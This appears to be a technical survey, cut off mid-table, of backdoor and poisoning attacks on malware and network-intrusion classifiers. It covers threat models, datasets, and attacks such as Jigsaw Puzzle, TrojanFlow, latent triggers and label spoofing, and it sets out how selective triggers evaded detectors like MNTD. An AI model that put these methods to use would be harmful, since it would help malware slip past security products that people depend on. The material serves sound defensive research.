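# Threat models for backdoor attacks and defences on malware and intrusion-detection classifiers

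## How security classifiers are trained and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during its training. The model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. In computer security, the models at risk include malware classifiers, which sort files into malicious and benign, and intrusion-detection classifiers, which do the same for network traffic. The attacker nearly always wants the output "benign", so that a malicious program containing the trigger passes as harmless. Attackers have an opportunity to plant backdoors because security companies retrain these classifiers on files and traffic from outside, some of which may come from the attackers.

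The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack on a model's training stage to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks in 2017 with BadNets, which targeted image classifiers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, applied them to classifiers of Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. Whether a backdoor attack works depends on the attacker's access, knowledge and resources, and on what the defender can do to counter it. A study's assumptions about these factors make up its threat model.

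### From collection to retraining

Security companies get Windows programs for training from threat-intelligence platforms, services that collect uploaded files and pass them on. Anyone, including malware authors, can upload files. VirusTotal, a widely used platform, scans each file with about 70 antivirus products and records which of them flag it. Companies also use data from their own customers and exchange files with competitors by agreement, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). There are too many files to check by hand. Severi and colleagues say companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, to which they may add a small set that their own staff have vetted.

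The label usually comes from counting how many antivirus products detect a file. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, called a program benign if no product on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. Joyce and colleagues use a lower threshold. They call a file malicious if five products without known business ties detect it, and benign if no product detects it on a re-scan at least 30 days after the first upload. Their collection includes 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first, which a company training on first-day labels would have treated as benign. The attacker usually does not choose the label, because the attacker does not run the antivirus products.

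Most classifiers in this literature take as input a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that software computes from the file. Static analysis computes the numbers without running the file, while dynamic analysis runs it in a virtual machine and records its behaviour. Severi and colleagues chose static analysis for their malware study because many commercial products use it to stop a program before it starts. Researchers call the set of possible vectors the feature space, and the real programs, documents and connections the problem space.

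A learning algorithm uses the vectors and labels to fit a function that scores each file. The company picks an operating threshold, the score above which the product flags a file as malicious, and deploys the model. Malware keeps changing, so a classifier does worse on files newer than its training data, which is called concept drift. The company therefore keeps collecting new files and retraining the model, and each round brings in any files attackers have uploaded since the last one.

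Network connections are processed similarly, with an extra step. A sensor captures the packets, and the monitoring program Zeek condenses them into a log. Each line describes one connection, giving its addresses, ports, protocol, start time, duration, packets and bytes in each direction, and whether it opened and closed normally. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) groups these lines by 30-second window, internal address and destination port, and computes counts, sums, minima and maxima for each group. If a laptop opens twelve connections to port 80 within one window, the classifier receives one vector summarising all twelve, along with the number of distinct outside addresses and destination ports the laptop contacted in that time.

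Labels for traffic tend to come from analysts or from a record of which machines were infected, and both cost money. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, point out that checking security data for tampering takes domain experts, whereas an organisation can hire crowd workers to check images or text. Retraining gives attackers a chance to tamper with the training data, as it does for file classifiers. NIST gives the example of detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain them on data from the running plant, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can make a later attack look normal.

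### The main datasets

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers work with public collections. Four of them recur in the experiments on backdoors.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, first version | Windows programs | 1.1 million: 600,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled for training, 200,000 for testing | 2,351 numbers per program |
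| Drebin | Android apps | 5,560 malicious, 123,453 benign | over 545,000 yes-or-no features per app |
| Contagio | PDF documents | 10,000, half of them malicious | 135 numbers per document |
| CTU-13, Neris scenario | Traffic on a university network with a botnet | about 9 million connections, mostly benign | statistics for each 30-second group of connections |

EMBER's vectors combine eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the Windows file format: general properties such as file size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and properties of the file's sections. The other three need no parsing: a count of each byte value, a measure of how byte values relate to local randomness, and statistics on readable strings, such as the number of web addresses. A program can import any number of functions, but the vector has a fixed length, so Anderson and Roth used feature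 hashing, in which a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots. Imported libraries get 256 slots and imported functions get 1,024, so imports fill more than half of the vector.

The test programs date from the last two months of 2017 and the training programs from before, so the classifier, like a deployed model, faces programs newer than those it was trained on. The dataset is easier to classify because files on which antivirus products disagree do not reach the 40-detection mark, and Anderson and Roth themselves called EMBER relatively "easy". Its successor, EMBER2024, holds 3.2 million files in six formats and uses 2,568 features, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still relies on a classifier trained on the 2018 release.

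Drebin's features record whether an app has certain properties, which come from its disassembled code or its manifest, the file in which an app declares the permissions and hardware it needs. Contagio's features follow the specification of an earlier PDF classifier, PDFRate. CTU-13 includes traffic from Neris, a botnet (a set of infected computers under common control), captured over three periods. Severi and colleagues trained their traffic classifiers on two of these periods and split the third, using 85% for testing and giving the attacker the other 15%.

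### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Poisoning is any attack on the training stage, usually by inserting or altering training samples. The earliest poisoning attacks targeted availability by lowering a model's overall accuracy. In an example from NIST's survey, Nelson and colleagues crafted spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it produced more false positives. Operators can usually detect such an attack because the standard performance metrics fall. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. A backdoor leaves the standard metrics almost unchanged, and the attacker can reuse it by adding the trigger to more malicious files.

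In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters a malicious file until the finished model classifies it as benign. The attacker often has to repeat the search for the next file, but researchers found a universal evasion against Cylance's commercial malware detector. A backdoor takes more effort at first but gives the attacker a general way past the classifier. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs, because the attacker must plant the trigger during training and present it later.

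In BadNets the attackers put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels. This is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker supplies samples and gives them false labels. A malware version would add the trigger to malicious programs and label them benign. In a clean-label attack the attacker supplies samples but does not control their labels. For malware this means adding the trigger to harmless programs and letting them enter the shared feeds, where antivirus products correctly label them benign.

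Correctly labelled files can corrupt a model if they share a pattern. When many benign training samples have the same combination of feature values, the learning algorithm shifts the boundary between the classes to accommodate them, and the combination becomes evidence that a file is harmless. In malware that later carries the combination, this evidence can outweigh the features that would otherwise have given it away. Severi and colleagues describe the poisoned points as competing with the surrounding data for control of the boundary. The poisoned points have more influence where other data are sparse or where the model had little confidence to begin with. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones, but their threat model is more realistic.

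### Notation and measures

Let F be the model that a company would have trained on clean data, and F_b the backdoored model. Each takes a vector and returns 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. X stands for ordinary inputs and X_b for malicious inputs with the trigger added. In the ideal attack, as Severi and colleagues define it in the malware study, three conditions hold:

- F_b(X) = F(X): on ordinary inputs the two models agree.
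- F(X_b) = 1: the clean model still detects the malware after the attacker has added the trigger.
- F_b(X_b) = 0: the backdoored model calls the same malware benign.

The condition on F(X_b) is needed because, if the clean model already classified triggered malware as benign, the trigger would be an ordinary evasion and the poisoning would have contributed nothing.

Real attacks meet these conditions only in part, and a few measures express how far. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, none with a trigger, and F sorts them like this:

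| | Called malicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious files | 950 | 50 |
| 10,000 benign files | 20 | 9,980 |

The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of malicious files that the model flags as malicious, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags, here 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 950 out of 970, or 97.9%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 950 / (2 × 950 + 20 + 50), or 0.964.

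None of these figures measures the backdoor. F_b could produce exactly the same table, so an owner who checked nothing else would find nothing wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the malicious files detected by F that F_b calls benign once the trigger is added. If F_b calls 760 of those 950 files benign, the ASR is 760 / 950, or 80%. This count excludes the 50 files that F missed because they would have passed anyway, although not every paper excludes them. Some papers instead report the accuracy of F_b on triggered malware, which is the complement of the ASR. In the malware study, Severi and colleagues report an accuracy of under 3% for one attack, which corresponds to an ASR above 97%.

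Accuracy is a poor guide when most samples are benign. In the example, it is 99.4% even though one malicious file in twenty gets through. On real traffic from CTU-13, one clean classifier in the network study reached an accuracy of 0.999 with a recall of 0.925, so it missed 7.5% of the malicious samples. Detection rates also mean little without the FPR. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites a detection rate above 92.99% at an FPR under 0.1% for the original EMBER model. Severi and colleagues trained the same type of model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to produce a score, and report about 98.3% detection at an FPR of 1.1%. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of threshold.

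### The parts of a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals fall under availability, integrity and privacy. A backdoor violates integrity because it makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants while the service keeps running. These goal categories are too coarse for a particular study, which must also specify which malware the attacker wants to get past the classifier.

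An attacker's capabilities, or access, fall into six categories. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the source code, and may be able to query the model and see its answers. The sixth category, "label limit", is whether the attacker can set the labels of the training samples.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. They often assume that the attacker knows which features the defender computes, which is an important assumption in security. An attacker who also knows the defence and designs the attack around it is called adaptive.

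The taxonomy has no separate dimension for the attacker's budget, but malware studies do state one. They usually measure it by the poisoning rate, which is the share of training samples that are poisoned. The rate depends on the denominator used. For example, 6,000 poisoned benign programs are 1% of EMBER's labelled training set but 2% of its benign half. Many studies also limit the trigger's size, measured by the number of features it modifies.

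In the network study, the attacker wants the classifier to treat botnet traffic as benign. The attacker can add traffic to the training data but cannot remove any or change its labels, and poisons as little as 0.1% of the training points. The attacker can query the classifier but not inspect it, and has a small labelled dataset similar to the defender's.

A threat model should also describe the defender, because NIST's dimensions cover only the attacker. In the mitigation study by Severi and colleagues, the defender aims to lower the ASR while keeping the FPR nearly unchanged, because every false alarm interrupts a customer's work and has to be investigated. The defender can cluster the training data and train several models, which is realistic because security models are small, but has no trusted clean set, meaning data already verified to be free of poison. By contrast, the defender in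 the 2020 malware study has a small clean set and knows that the attacker will target the most influential features.

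## The attacker's goal: which malware the backdoor should protect

An attacker who plants a backdoor must decide which malicious files the trigger should get past the classifier. In the 2020 malware study, Severi and colleagues assumed the broadest goal, a trigger that protects any malware carrying it. An attacker who uses only one kind of malware needs the trigger to protect only that kind. Researchers often describe these narrower goals by malware family, a group of samples with a common origin and usually a lot of shared code.

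Let A(x) be the file x after the attacker has added the trigger, and let F and F_b again be the clean and the backdoored model, with 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. The main goals are then:

- Universal: F_b(A(x)) = 0 for every malicious file x.
- Selective: F_b(A(x)) = 0 if x belongs to the attacker's own family, and F_b(A(x)) = 1 for all other malware.
- Instance-targeted: F_b(A(t)) = 0 for one chosen malicious file t.
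- Redirection between families: F_b(A(x)) = k for every x in family s, where F_b now returns the name of a family and the attacker has chosen k.

In all four cases the attacker also wants F_b(x) = F(x) for files without the trigger, so that the owner sees nothing unusual. The redirection condition follows *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), whose example is a sticker that makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attacker might want a family classifier to label ransomware as adware, so that analysts leave the ransomware for later.

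Redirection is a targeted attack in the usual sense, because the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. These goals differ greatly in a classifier with 100 families, where each sample has 99 wrong labels. A detector with two classes has only one wrong answer for a malicious file, "benign", so the two kinds of attack are the same. In malware research, "targeted" therefore tends to describe which inputs the attacker wants misclassified. In *PBP*, a defence for malware classifiers, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) distinguish universal from family-targeted backdoors in this sense.

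### Earlier attacks on chosen families and files

Some earlier attacks hid selected malware by poisoning alone. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) summarises one such attack on a logistic regression model. The poisoned model missed over 80% of the selected malware but detected other malware about as well as before. The contamination rate was 15%, which is a lot of data for an outsider to supply.

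Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) argued in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* that defenders can easily catch attacks on whole families by testing each family separately. Their test used 20 files from each of 234 EMBER families and raised an alarm if a family's detection rate fell by more than 20 percentage points after retraining. It caught about 99% of family attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%.

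Shapira and colleagues' alternative was to protect a single file. They added the same harmless content to the chosen malicious file and to the benign files most similar to it, then retrained the classifier. They did this for 100 files from each of the 234 families, or 23,400 files. To bring detection to zero, they had to poison on average 8.7% of the training set for a decision-tree model and 7.5% for a neural network, or roughly 52,000 and 45,000 files. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the family check now caught fewer than 0.2% of the attacks. They estimate that complete success against a real company would take a few million files.

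Their formal condition does not cover other malware that carries the same trigger, and they tested the rest of the model's behaviour only on files without the trigger. The trigger may therefore have worked for other malware too. If so, the attacker planted a nearly universal backdoor but used it for only one file.

### How Jigsaw Puzzle makes a trigger selective

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the attacker's motives. Malware authors have little reason to protect their rivals' malware, and a trigger that works on any malware leaves a larger trace in the model, which a defender may find. The paper's trigger therefore works only in combination with traits the attacker's samples already share.

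They divide the files into target malware T, remaining malware R and benign apps B, and set three conditions for the backdoored model:

- It classifies T with the trigger as benign.
- It classifies R with the trigger as malicious.
- It classifies B with the trigger as benign.

The trigger is a set of yes-or-no features that the attacker switches on. To find one, the attacker minimises a penalty:

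5 × L_T + L_R + L_B + 0.001 × (number of features in the trigger)

L_T is large when the model classifies triggered target malware as malicious, L_R when it classifies other triggered malware as benign, and L_B when it classifies triggered benign apps as malicious. The formula's last term keeps the trigger small. The weight of 5 means the attacker would rather protect some rivals by accident than lose protection for their own malware. A higher weight does not always help. For Mobisec, one of the families tested, raising it to 10 lowered the ASR from 97.9% to 71.3%, because the search no longer found a trigger that worked well for both target and other malware.

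The calculation is circular because the effect of a trigger depends on a model that has already learned it. Yang and colleagues therefore alternate between adjusting the trigger against a local model and retraining that model on benign apps carrying the new trigger. During retraining, another loss term keeps the local model accurate on ordinary apps. The attacker then discards the local model and supplies only the benign apps carrying the trigger, which makes this a clean-label attack.

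The method depends on samples from the same malware family having similar features. In all ten families the researchers examined, samples were on average closer in feature space to each other than to samples from other families. The gap was wide for Mobisec (an average distance of 4.7 within the family and 7.3 to other families) but narrow for Youmi (7.9 and 8.2).

### Success on the attacker's malware and on everyone else's

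The experiments used 134,759 benign Android apps and 14,775 malware samples from 400 families, all from 2015 and 2016. An app counted as benign if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. The classifier was a small neural network with 10,000 Drebin-style features. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training set, about 100 benign apps. In the main test, the attacker knew the training data and the model's design.

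The table gives the ASR as a percentage of the malware that the clean model detects. "Vectors" means that the researchers changed only the numbers the classifier receives. "Real apps" means that the trigger had to come from code they could insert into working apps. The last column gives the results of a vector test on newer samples of the same families.

| Family | Samples | Own malware, vectors | Other malware, vectors | Own malware, real apps | Other malware, real apps | Own malware from 2017–2020 |
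|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 97.7 | 18.3 | 88.2 | 3.6 | 65.8 |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9 | 23.4 | 92.5 | 13.3 | 87.8 |
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0 | 28.2 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 47.8 |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0 | 47.6 | 92.6 | 87.5 | 69.0 |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6 | 66.3 | 88.9 | 62.8 | 83.0 |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4 | 50.0 | 92.0 | 41.8 | 78.1 |
| Anydown | 188 | 95.9 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 28.5 | 83.1 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7 | 8.7 | 79.1 | 4.1 | no samples |
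| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2 | 12.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 99.8 | 91.9 | no samples |

In the vector experiments, the attack success rate on the attacker's own malware exceeded 90% for seven of the ten families. The trigger caused the models to misclassify at most 0.09% of benign apps as malicious. On files without a trigger, the backdoored models had F1 scores between 0.912 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model.

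How often the trigger also protects other malware varies greatly by target family. Cussul and Tencentprotect have features that are also common in the rest of the malware, so a trigger that fits them fits many other samples. A simple regression separated these two families from the rest less well than it separated Mobisec and Leadbolt. Airpush is itself harder to protect, because its samples tend to have many features typical of malware, which a small trigger may not outweigh. Doubling the weights on both kinds of malware raised Airpush's ASR to 90.8%, but the trigger then also protected 42.3% of other malware.

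Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to protect each of the 13 largest families, which together make up 80% of the malware, and counted eight of these attacks as successes. Among the other five, the trigger for Dowgin protected 97.7% of Dowgin samples but also 85.4% of malware from other families. The trigger for Artemis protected fewer than 60% of the samples in either group.

In real apps, the trigger loses much of its selectivity for some families. The code that supplies a trigger feature usually brings other features with it, and these can look benign in any malware. For Adwo, Youmi, Airpush and Kuguo, the trigger protected between 87.5% and 99.2% of other malware, so the attack still worked but the backdoor was in effect universal. The paper counts the remaining six families as selective, though Cussul is a doubtful case. Adding a penalty for unwanted features lowered the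 rate on other malware to 59.3% for Adwo and 54.8% for Youmi, but it also lowered the rate on the families' own samples to 87.0% and 73.2% respectively.

The main test favours the attacker, so the researchers repeated the attack on three families with a less knowledgeable attacker. An attacker with a random 10% of the training data achieved 95.0% for Mobisec, 75.0% for Leadbolt and 49.4% for Tencentprotect. When the defender used a different kind of model, a support vector machine, the default of about 100 poisoned apps was enough for Mobisec (92.2%) but gave only 20.2% for Leadbolt and 12.6% for Tencentprotect. Using five times as many poisoned apps raised Leadbolt to 75.5% and Tencentprotect to 79.7%, but it also made the attack less selective, with all three triggers protecting around half of the other malware.

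A defender may already have samples of the malware family the attacker wants to protect. The 2022 preprint of *Jigsaw Puzzle* included about two thirds of the target samples in the training set, labelled malicious and without the trigger. The attack success rate stayed above 88% for all three families.

The last column of the table shows how well the trigger works on newer malware. The researchers took the classifiers they had poisoned with 2015–2016 data and added the old trigger to samples from 2017 to 2020. They counted only samples that the classifier still detected without the trigger. Seven of the eight available families had an ASR above 65%. Adwo reached only 47.8%, because its newer samples contain many malicious features. Since the classifier stayed the same, the test shows that the trigger can survive changes in the malware, but not whether the backdoor would survive several years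 of retraining on new data.

### Results against four detectors

Yang and colleagues tested whether selectivity makes a backdoor harder to find. Their strongest detector was MNTD, which trains a second classifier on thousands of clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. They report its performance as an AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

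MNTD detected models backdoored by the explanation-guided universal attack from the 2020 malware study with an AUC of 0.919 on Windows programs and 0.862 on Android apps. For a simpler universal backdoor on the Android data, the AUC was 0.960. With the same settings, MNTD's AUC against Jigsaw Puzzle was only 0.518–0.545 for vectors and 0.514–0.524 for real apps. Giving MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could add to real apps made no difference.

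The other detectors did no better:

- STRIP, which examines inputs by mixing them with clean samples, had an AUC of 0.801 on the simple universal backdoor and at most 0.486 on Jigsaw Puzzle.
- Activation Clustering looks for an unusual group within each class of the training data. By its size rule, it marked the malware class as poisoned in every model, although the attack does not touch malware during training. It marked the benign class in two of three clean models and two of three poisoned ones.
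- Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that moves all samples to one class. The changes it found for the benign class involved 21 features in each clean model and 20 to 28 in the backdoored ones, too similar to tell them apart.

Selectivity is probably only part of the explanation. On Android apps, the explanation-guided attack had an ASR of only 33.7% at Jigsaw Puzzle's poisoning rate of 0.1%, so the researchers used a rate of 4% and an 80-feature trigger when testing MNTD on it. Those models were therefore trained on far more poisoned data. The attack was also confined to 309 features, and triggers from a small pool are easier for a defender to imitate. In the vector experiments, the Cussul backdoor evaded MNTD even though its trigger protected two thirds of other malware.

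In a harder test, where the attacker had 30% of the training data and the wrong kind of model, the real-app triggers for Mobisec and Tencentprotect protected over 80% of other malware, and MNTD still failed to detect the backdoored models. Its AUC was below 0.12, so it usually ranked them as less suspicious than the clean ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models MNTD was trained on and those it examined.

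Defenders know neither the trigger nor the family it protects, so they could search for a separate trigger in each family. The paper suggests this but predicts that attackers would respond by splitting their malware into subfamilies with a trigger for each. It also suggests removing features specific to one family, which would make selective triggers harder to construct, but it tests neither idea. The family check by Shapira and colleagues would probably miss a selective backdoor too, because the classifier should still detect the protected family when the trigger is absent.

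### Why an average success rate misleads

The attacker's goal also determines how a study should count successes. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious files that the clean model detects, of which 40 belong to the attacker. An evaluator adds the trigger to all of them and counts how many the backdoored model classifies as benign, before and after applying a defence.

| | Attacker's 40 files | Other 960 files | All 1,000 files |
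|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 38 (95%) | 96 (10%) | 134 (13.4%) |
| After the defence | 38 (95%) | 0 (0%) | 38 (3.8%) |

The average of 13.4% makes the attack look largely unsuccessful, even though 95% of the attacker's files get through. The defence seems to remove most of the attack's remaining success, but it only stops the trigger from working for other people's malware, which the attacker did not care about. The same happens with real figures. Leadbolt made up 1.4% of the Android malware, so the weighted average of its 92.7% ASR and the 8.7% ASR for the rest would be about 10%.

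Reporting only the rate on the attacker's own malware hides whether the trigger also protects other malware. For Airpush in real apps, the rate was 100%, but it was also 99.2% for other malware, so the trigger was no longer selective.

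## The attacker's access: training data, labels or the whole model

The attacker in Yang and colleagues' study supplies about a hundred harmless apps and cannot choose their labels, which is close to the least access a poisoning attacker can have. In other studies, the attacker can falsify labels, or train the entire model and hand it to the victim. More access makes a backdoor easier to plant, but fewer people have it. The table lists five kinds of access, roughly from strongest to weakest.

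| Access | What the attacker controls | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the finished model | Training data, labels, training procedure and parameters | A seller of detection engines, a training service, anyone who uploads models to a public repository |
| Publishing a dataset | Samples and their labels | The maintainer of a public dataset, or someone who tampers with a copy |
| Controlling labels | Labels of some samples in the victim's own training set | An employee who labels data or manages updates |
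| Taking part in federated training | One participant's data, labels and model updates | A member organisation, or an intruder in its systems |
| Contributing to a feed | The content of some samples | Anyone who can upload files or send traffic to a monitored network |

The order is approximate. Unlike a dataset publisher, a participant in federated training can manipulate the model's parameters directly, but the other participants' updates dilute the effect.

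### Supplying the finished model

BadNets assumed that the victim either pays someone else to train a model and checks only its accuracy on held-out data, or downloads a trained model and adapts it. In the malware study, Severi and colleagues argue that neither situation fits security companies, which avoid risk, train their own models and control the software even when they rent the hardware. In the network study, Severi and colleagues say the assumption that the victim uses a supplied model is "rapidly becoming obsolete" in security, because companies increasingly distrust outside model providers.

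*TrojanFlow*, an attack on neural networks that classify network traffic, takes the opposite view. It assumes that most developers and users cannot afford to train a powerful network and so turn to commercial training services or public model collections. In *PBP*, Nguyen and colleagues also assume a downloaded model. *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023), by D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano, adds a third argument. It points out that some commercial antivirus products are built on engines bought from competitors, and a competitor could sell an engine with a backdoor in it.

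None of these studies measures how often companies use outside models. The cost argument looks weak for classifiers of this size, since the TrojanFlow experiments ran on one server with a single graphics processor and used 10,000 traffic samples. A better reason to take the threat seriously is that companies buy engines, which can affect even a company that trains all its other models itself. The two sides also consider different victims. A large antivirus company has the staff and data to train a classifier, whereas a small network operator may just install one.

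TrojanFlow shows how much an attacker gains by controlling the training. Its classifier receives the sizes of up to 256 successive packets. A second network, the generator, looks at a traffic sample and the one before it and computes a small increase for each packet size, so every sample gets its own trigger. Training alternates between two steps:

- The classifier learns to label ordinary samples correctly and triggered samples as the attacker's chosen class.
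- The generator learns to produce triggers that the current classifier assigns to the chosen class, with a penalty on the size of the increases.

In TrojanFlow, the attacker trains the generator and the model together, so each adapts to the other, and then delivers that model. The Jigsaw Puzzle attacker can only hope that the victim's model learns the same trigger as the local one.

The experiments used traffic from ten applications, such as Netflix and Skype. The attacker added triggers to 20% of the training samples from classes other than the target and gave them the target label. The backdoored convolutional classifier identified 97.6% of ordinary samples correctly and assigned 99.6% of triggered samples to the target class. The trigger increased traffic volume by 0.02%. A fixed trigger modelled on BadNets succeeded in 12.2% of cases and increased the volume by 9.2%.

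These results concern identifying applications and VPN traffic. *TrojanFlow* proposes hiding an intrusion by choosing "normal traffic" as the target class, but does not test this. The VPN results also need checking, because all six success rates for classifiers based on packet sizes exactly match those for the application task.

An attacker might also alter a finished model without training it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes researchers who took image models out of Android apps, inserted a trigger detector that overrides the model's output, and repackaged the apps. A real attacker would still have to get the altered apps onto victims' devices. D'Onghia and colleagues doubt that the approach would work against an antivirus company, because its engineers would probably notice extra layers in their model.

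### Publishing a poisoned dataset

Someone who publishes a dataset can choose both the samples and the labels, so they can mount a dirty-label attack on anyone who trains on it. Large antivirus companies are unlikely victims because they need far more programs than even EMBER2024 contains. Researchers are more exposed, as are companies building their first product.

The publisher has less control when users check the labels. D'Onghia and colleagues downloaded malware from VirusShare, a public collection, and harmless programs from software repositories and clean Windows installations. They looked up every file on VirusTotal and kept malware only if at least 90% of the antivirus engines detected it, and harmless programs only if none did. A publisher who had labelled malware as benign would have gained nothing, because the researchers would have discarded those files. A malicious publisher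 could still include harmless files with a trigger, but that takes no more access than contributing to a feed. Users who download only feature vectors cannot scan the files, so they have to trust the labels.

### Controlling the labels

An employee who labels training files or manages updates could carry out a dirty-label attack. D'Onghia and colleagues compared this insider with an outsider who supplies files but cannot label them. The attacks targeted MalConv and AvastNet, two convolutional neural networks that learn features directly from a program's raw bytes.

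They first trained both networks on 250,000 malicious and 250,000 harmless programs. They then simulated a product update with about 32,000 newer malicious programs and as many harmless ones. The attack took place during this update. The trigger was a fixed sequence of random bytes that did not affect how the program ran. To test the attack, they added the trigger to 4,000 malicious programs and counted how many the updated network missed.

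| Attacker | Trigger | Poisoning rate | AvastNet misses | MalConv misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, maximum effect | 175 bytes | 30% | 90% | 91% |
| Insider, stealthier | 100 or 150 bytes | 30% | 82% | 79% |
| Outsider, best result | 2,000 bytes | 5% (AvastNet), 30% (MalConv) | 39.4% | 8.5% |

After a clean update, AvastNet missed 1% of this malware and MalConv 4%, so the outsider achieved almost nothing against MalConv. The trigger had some effect against AvastNet, but adding more poison did not reliably strengthen it. The insider's stronger attack reduced accuracy on ordinary files by 4.4% for AvastNet and 7.4% for MalConv, a drop the company might notice. The stealthier version stopped training before detection of ordinary malware got worse.

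The way the networks learn plausibly explains the difference between the two attackers. When an insider labels a malicious program as benign, everything in the file except the trigger suggests the opposite label, so the network can reduce its error only by giving the trigger a lot of weight. A harmless program with the right label already contains plenty of evidence that it is harmless, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the error. D'Onghia and colleagues also suggest that the pooling layers in their networks, which keep the strongest signals from a file and discard weaker ones, may discard the trigger's signal.

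They then designed a clean-label attack that deals with this problem. Its trigger, which they call a latent trigger, is a pattern of values among the features the network computes internally. The attacker chooses a few of these features at random and sets each target value above the average for both malicious and harmless programs, so that the pooling layer keeps it. Different bytes can produce the same internal values, so poisoned files need not share any byte sequence.

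An attacker who knew MalConv's design and parameters got all 4,000 triggered programs past it at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. This attacker had no control over labels but knew exactly how the network processes a file. With less knowledge the attack was much weaker:

- An attacker who knew the design but neither the parameters nor the training data reached 32%, at a poisoning rate of 9%.
- An attacker who also had 20% of the original training data reached 38%, at a rate of 3%.

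The paper calculates these rates from different totals. Its 0.1% is 32 files out of 32,000, but its 3% and 9% are 15,000 and 45,000 files out of the original 500,000. An outsider would find it far harder to supply 45,000 files than 32.

Retraining on a small clean dataset removed the backdoors with fixed triggers. D'Onghia and colleagues tested STRIP and MNTD, which Yang and colleagues also used, against the latent trigger. Neither detector was reliable.

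### Influencing antivirus labels from outside

Clean-label studies assume that outsiders cannot falsify labels. In the malware study, Severi and colleagues state that an attacker could not possibly control labels that several independent antivirus engines produce. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) shows that outsiders can influence such labels in one direction, from harmless to malicious. Its attack, called label spoofing, alters harmless Android apps so that antivirus products flag them as malicious, although the altered apps still do nothing harmful.

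The attackers in this study want either to make a malware detector perform worse in general or to make it flag a competitor's legitimate app, which would harm the competitor's reputation and sales. They have no malware to hide. In the journal version, accepted for publication in 2026, Lan and colleagues say they do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on public uploads. The victims are other classifiers whose trainers treat the combined antivirus verdicts as the truth.

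To test whether an attacker could influence the labels, Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal and later had them deleted. Every app was flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines. None of the 20,284 control apps, which had gone through the same processing without the key alteration, was flagged.

The trainer's rule determines whether 13 detections are enough to label an app as malware. They exceed the four that Yang and colleagues required, and probably the five unrelated products that EMBER2024 required, but fall far short of the more than 40 required in the original EMBER and the 90% required by D'Onghia and colleagues. Under those stricter rules the trainer would discard the apps, because they no longer count as benign either. A strict rule also removes genuine malware on which the engines disagree.

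The alteration must also not show up in the features the classifier uses, so that the classifier receives what looks like an ordinary harmless app with a malicious label. Lan and colleagues found that three widely used sets of Android features, including Drebin's, did not cover the part of the app their attack altered.

They simulated the poisoning itself by changing labels in a dataset of about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. They used 80% of the apps for training. The table gives the percentage of malware detected with Drebin features, averaged over ten random splits. The percentages of spoofed apps are shares of the whole training set, so 1% is 328 apps.

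| Classifier | FPR | No spoofed apps | 1% spoofed | 10% spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.1% | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 |
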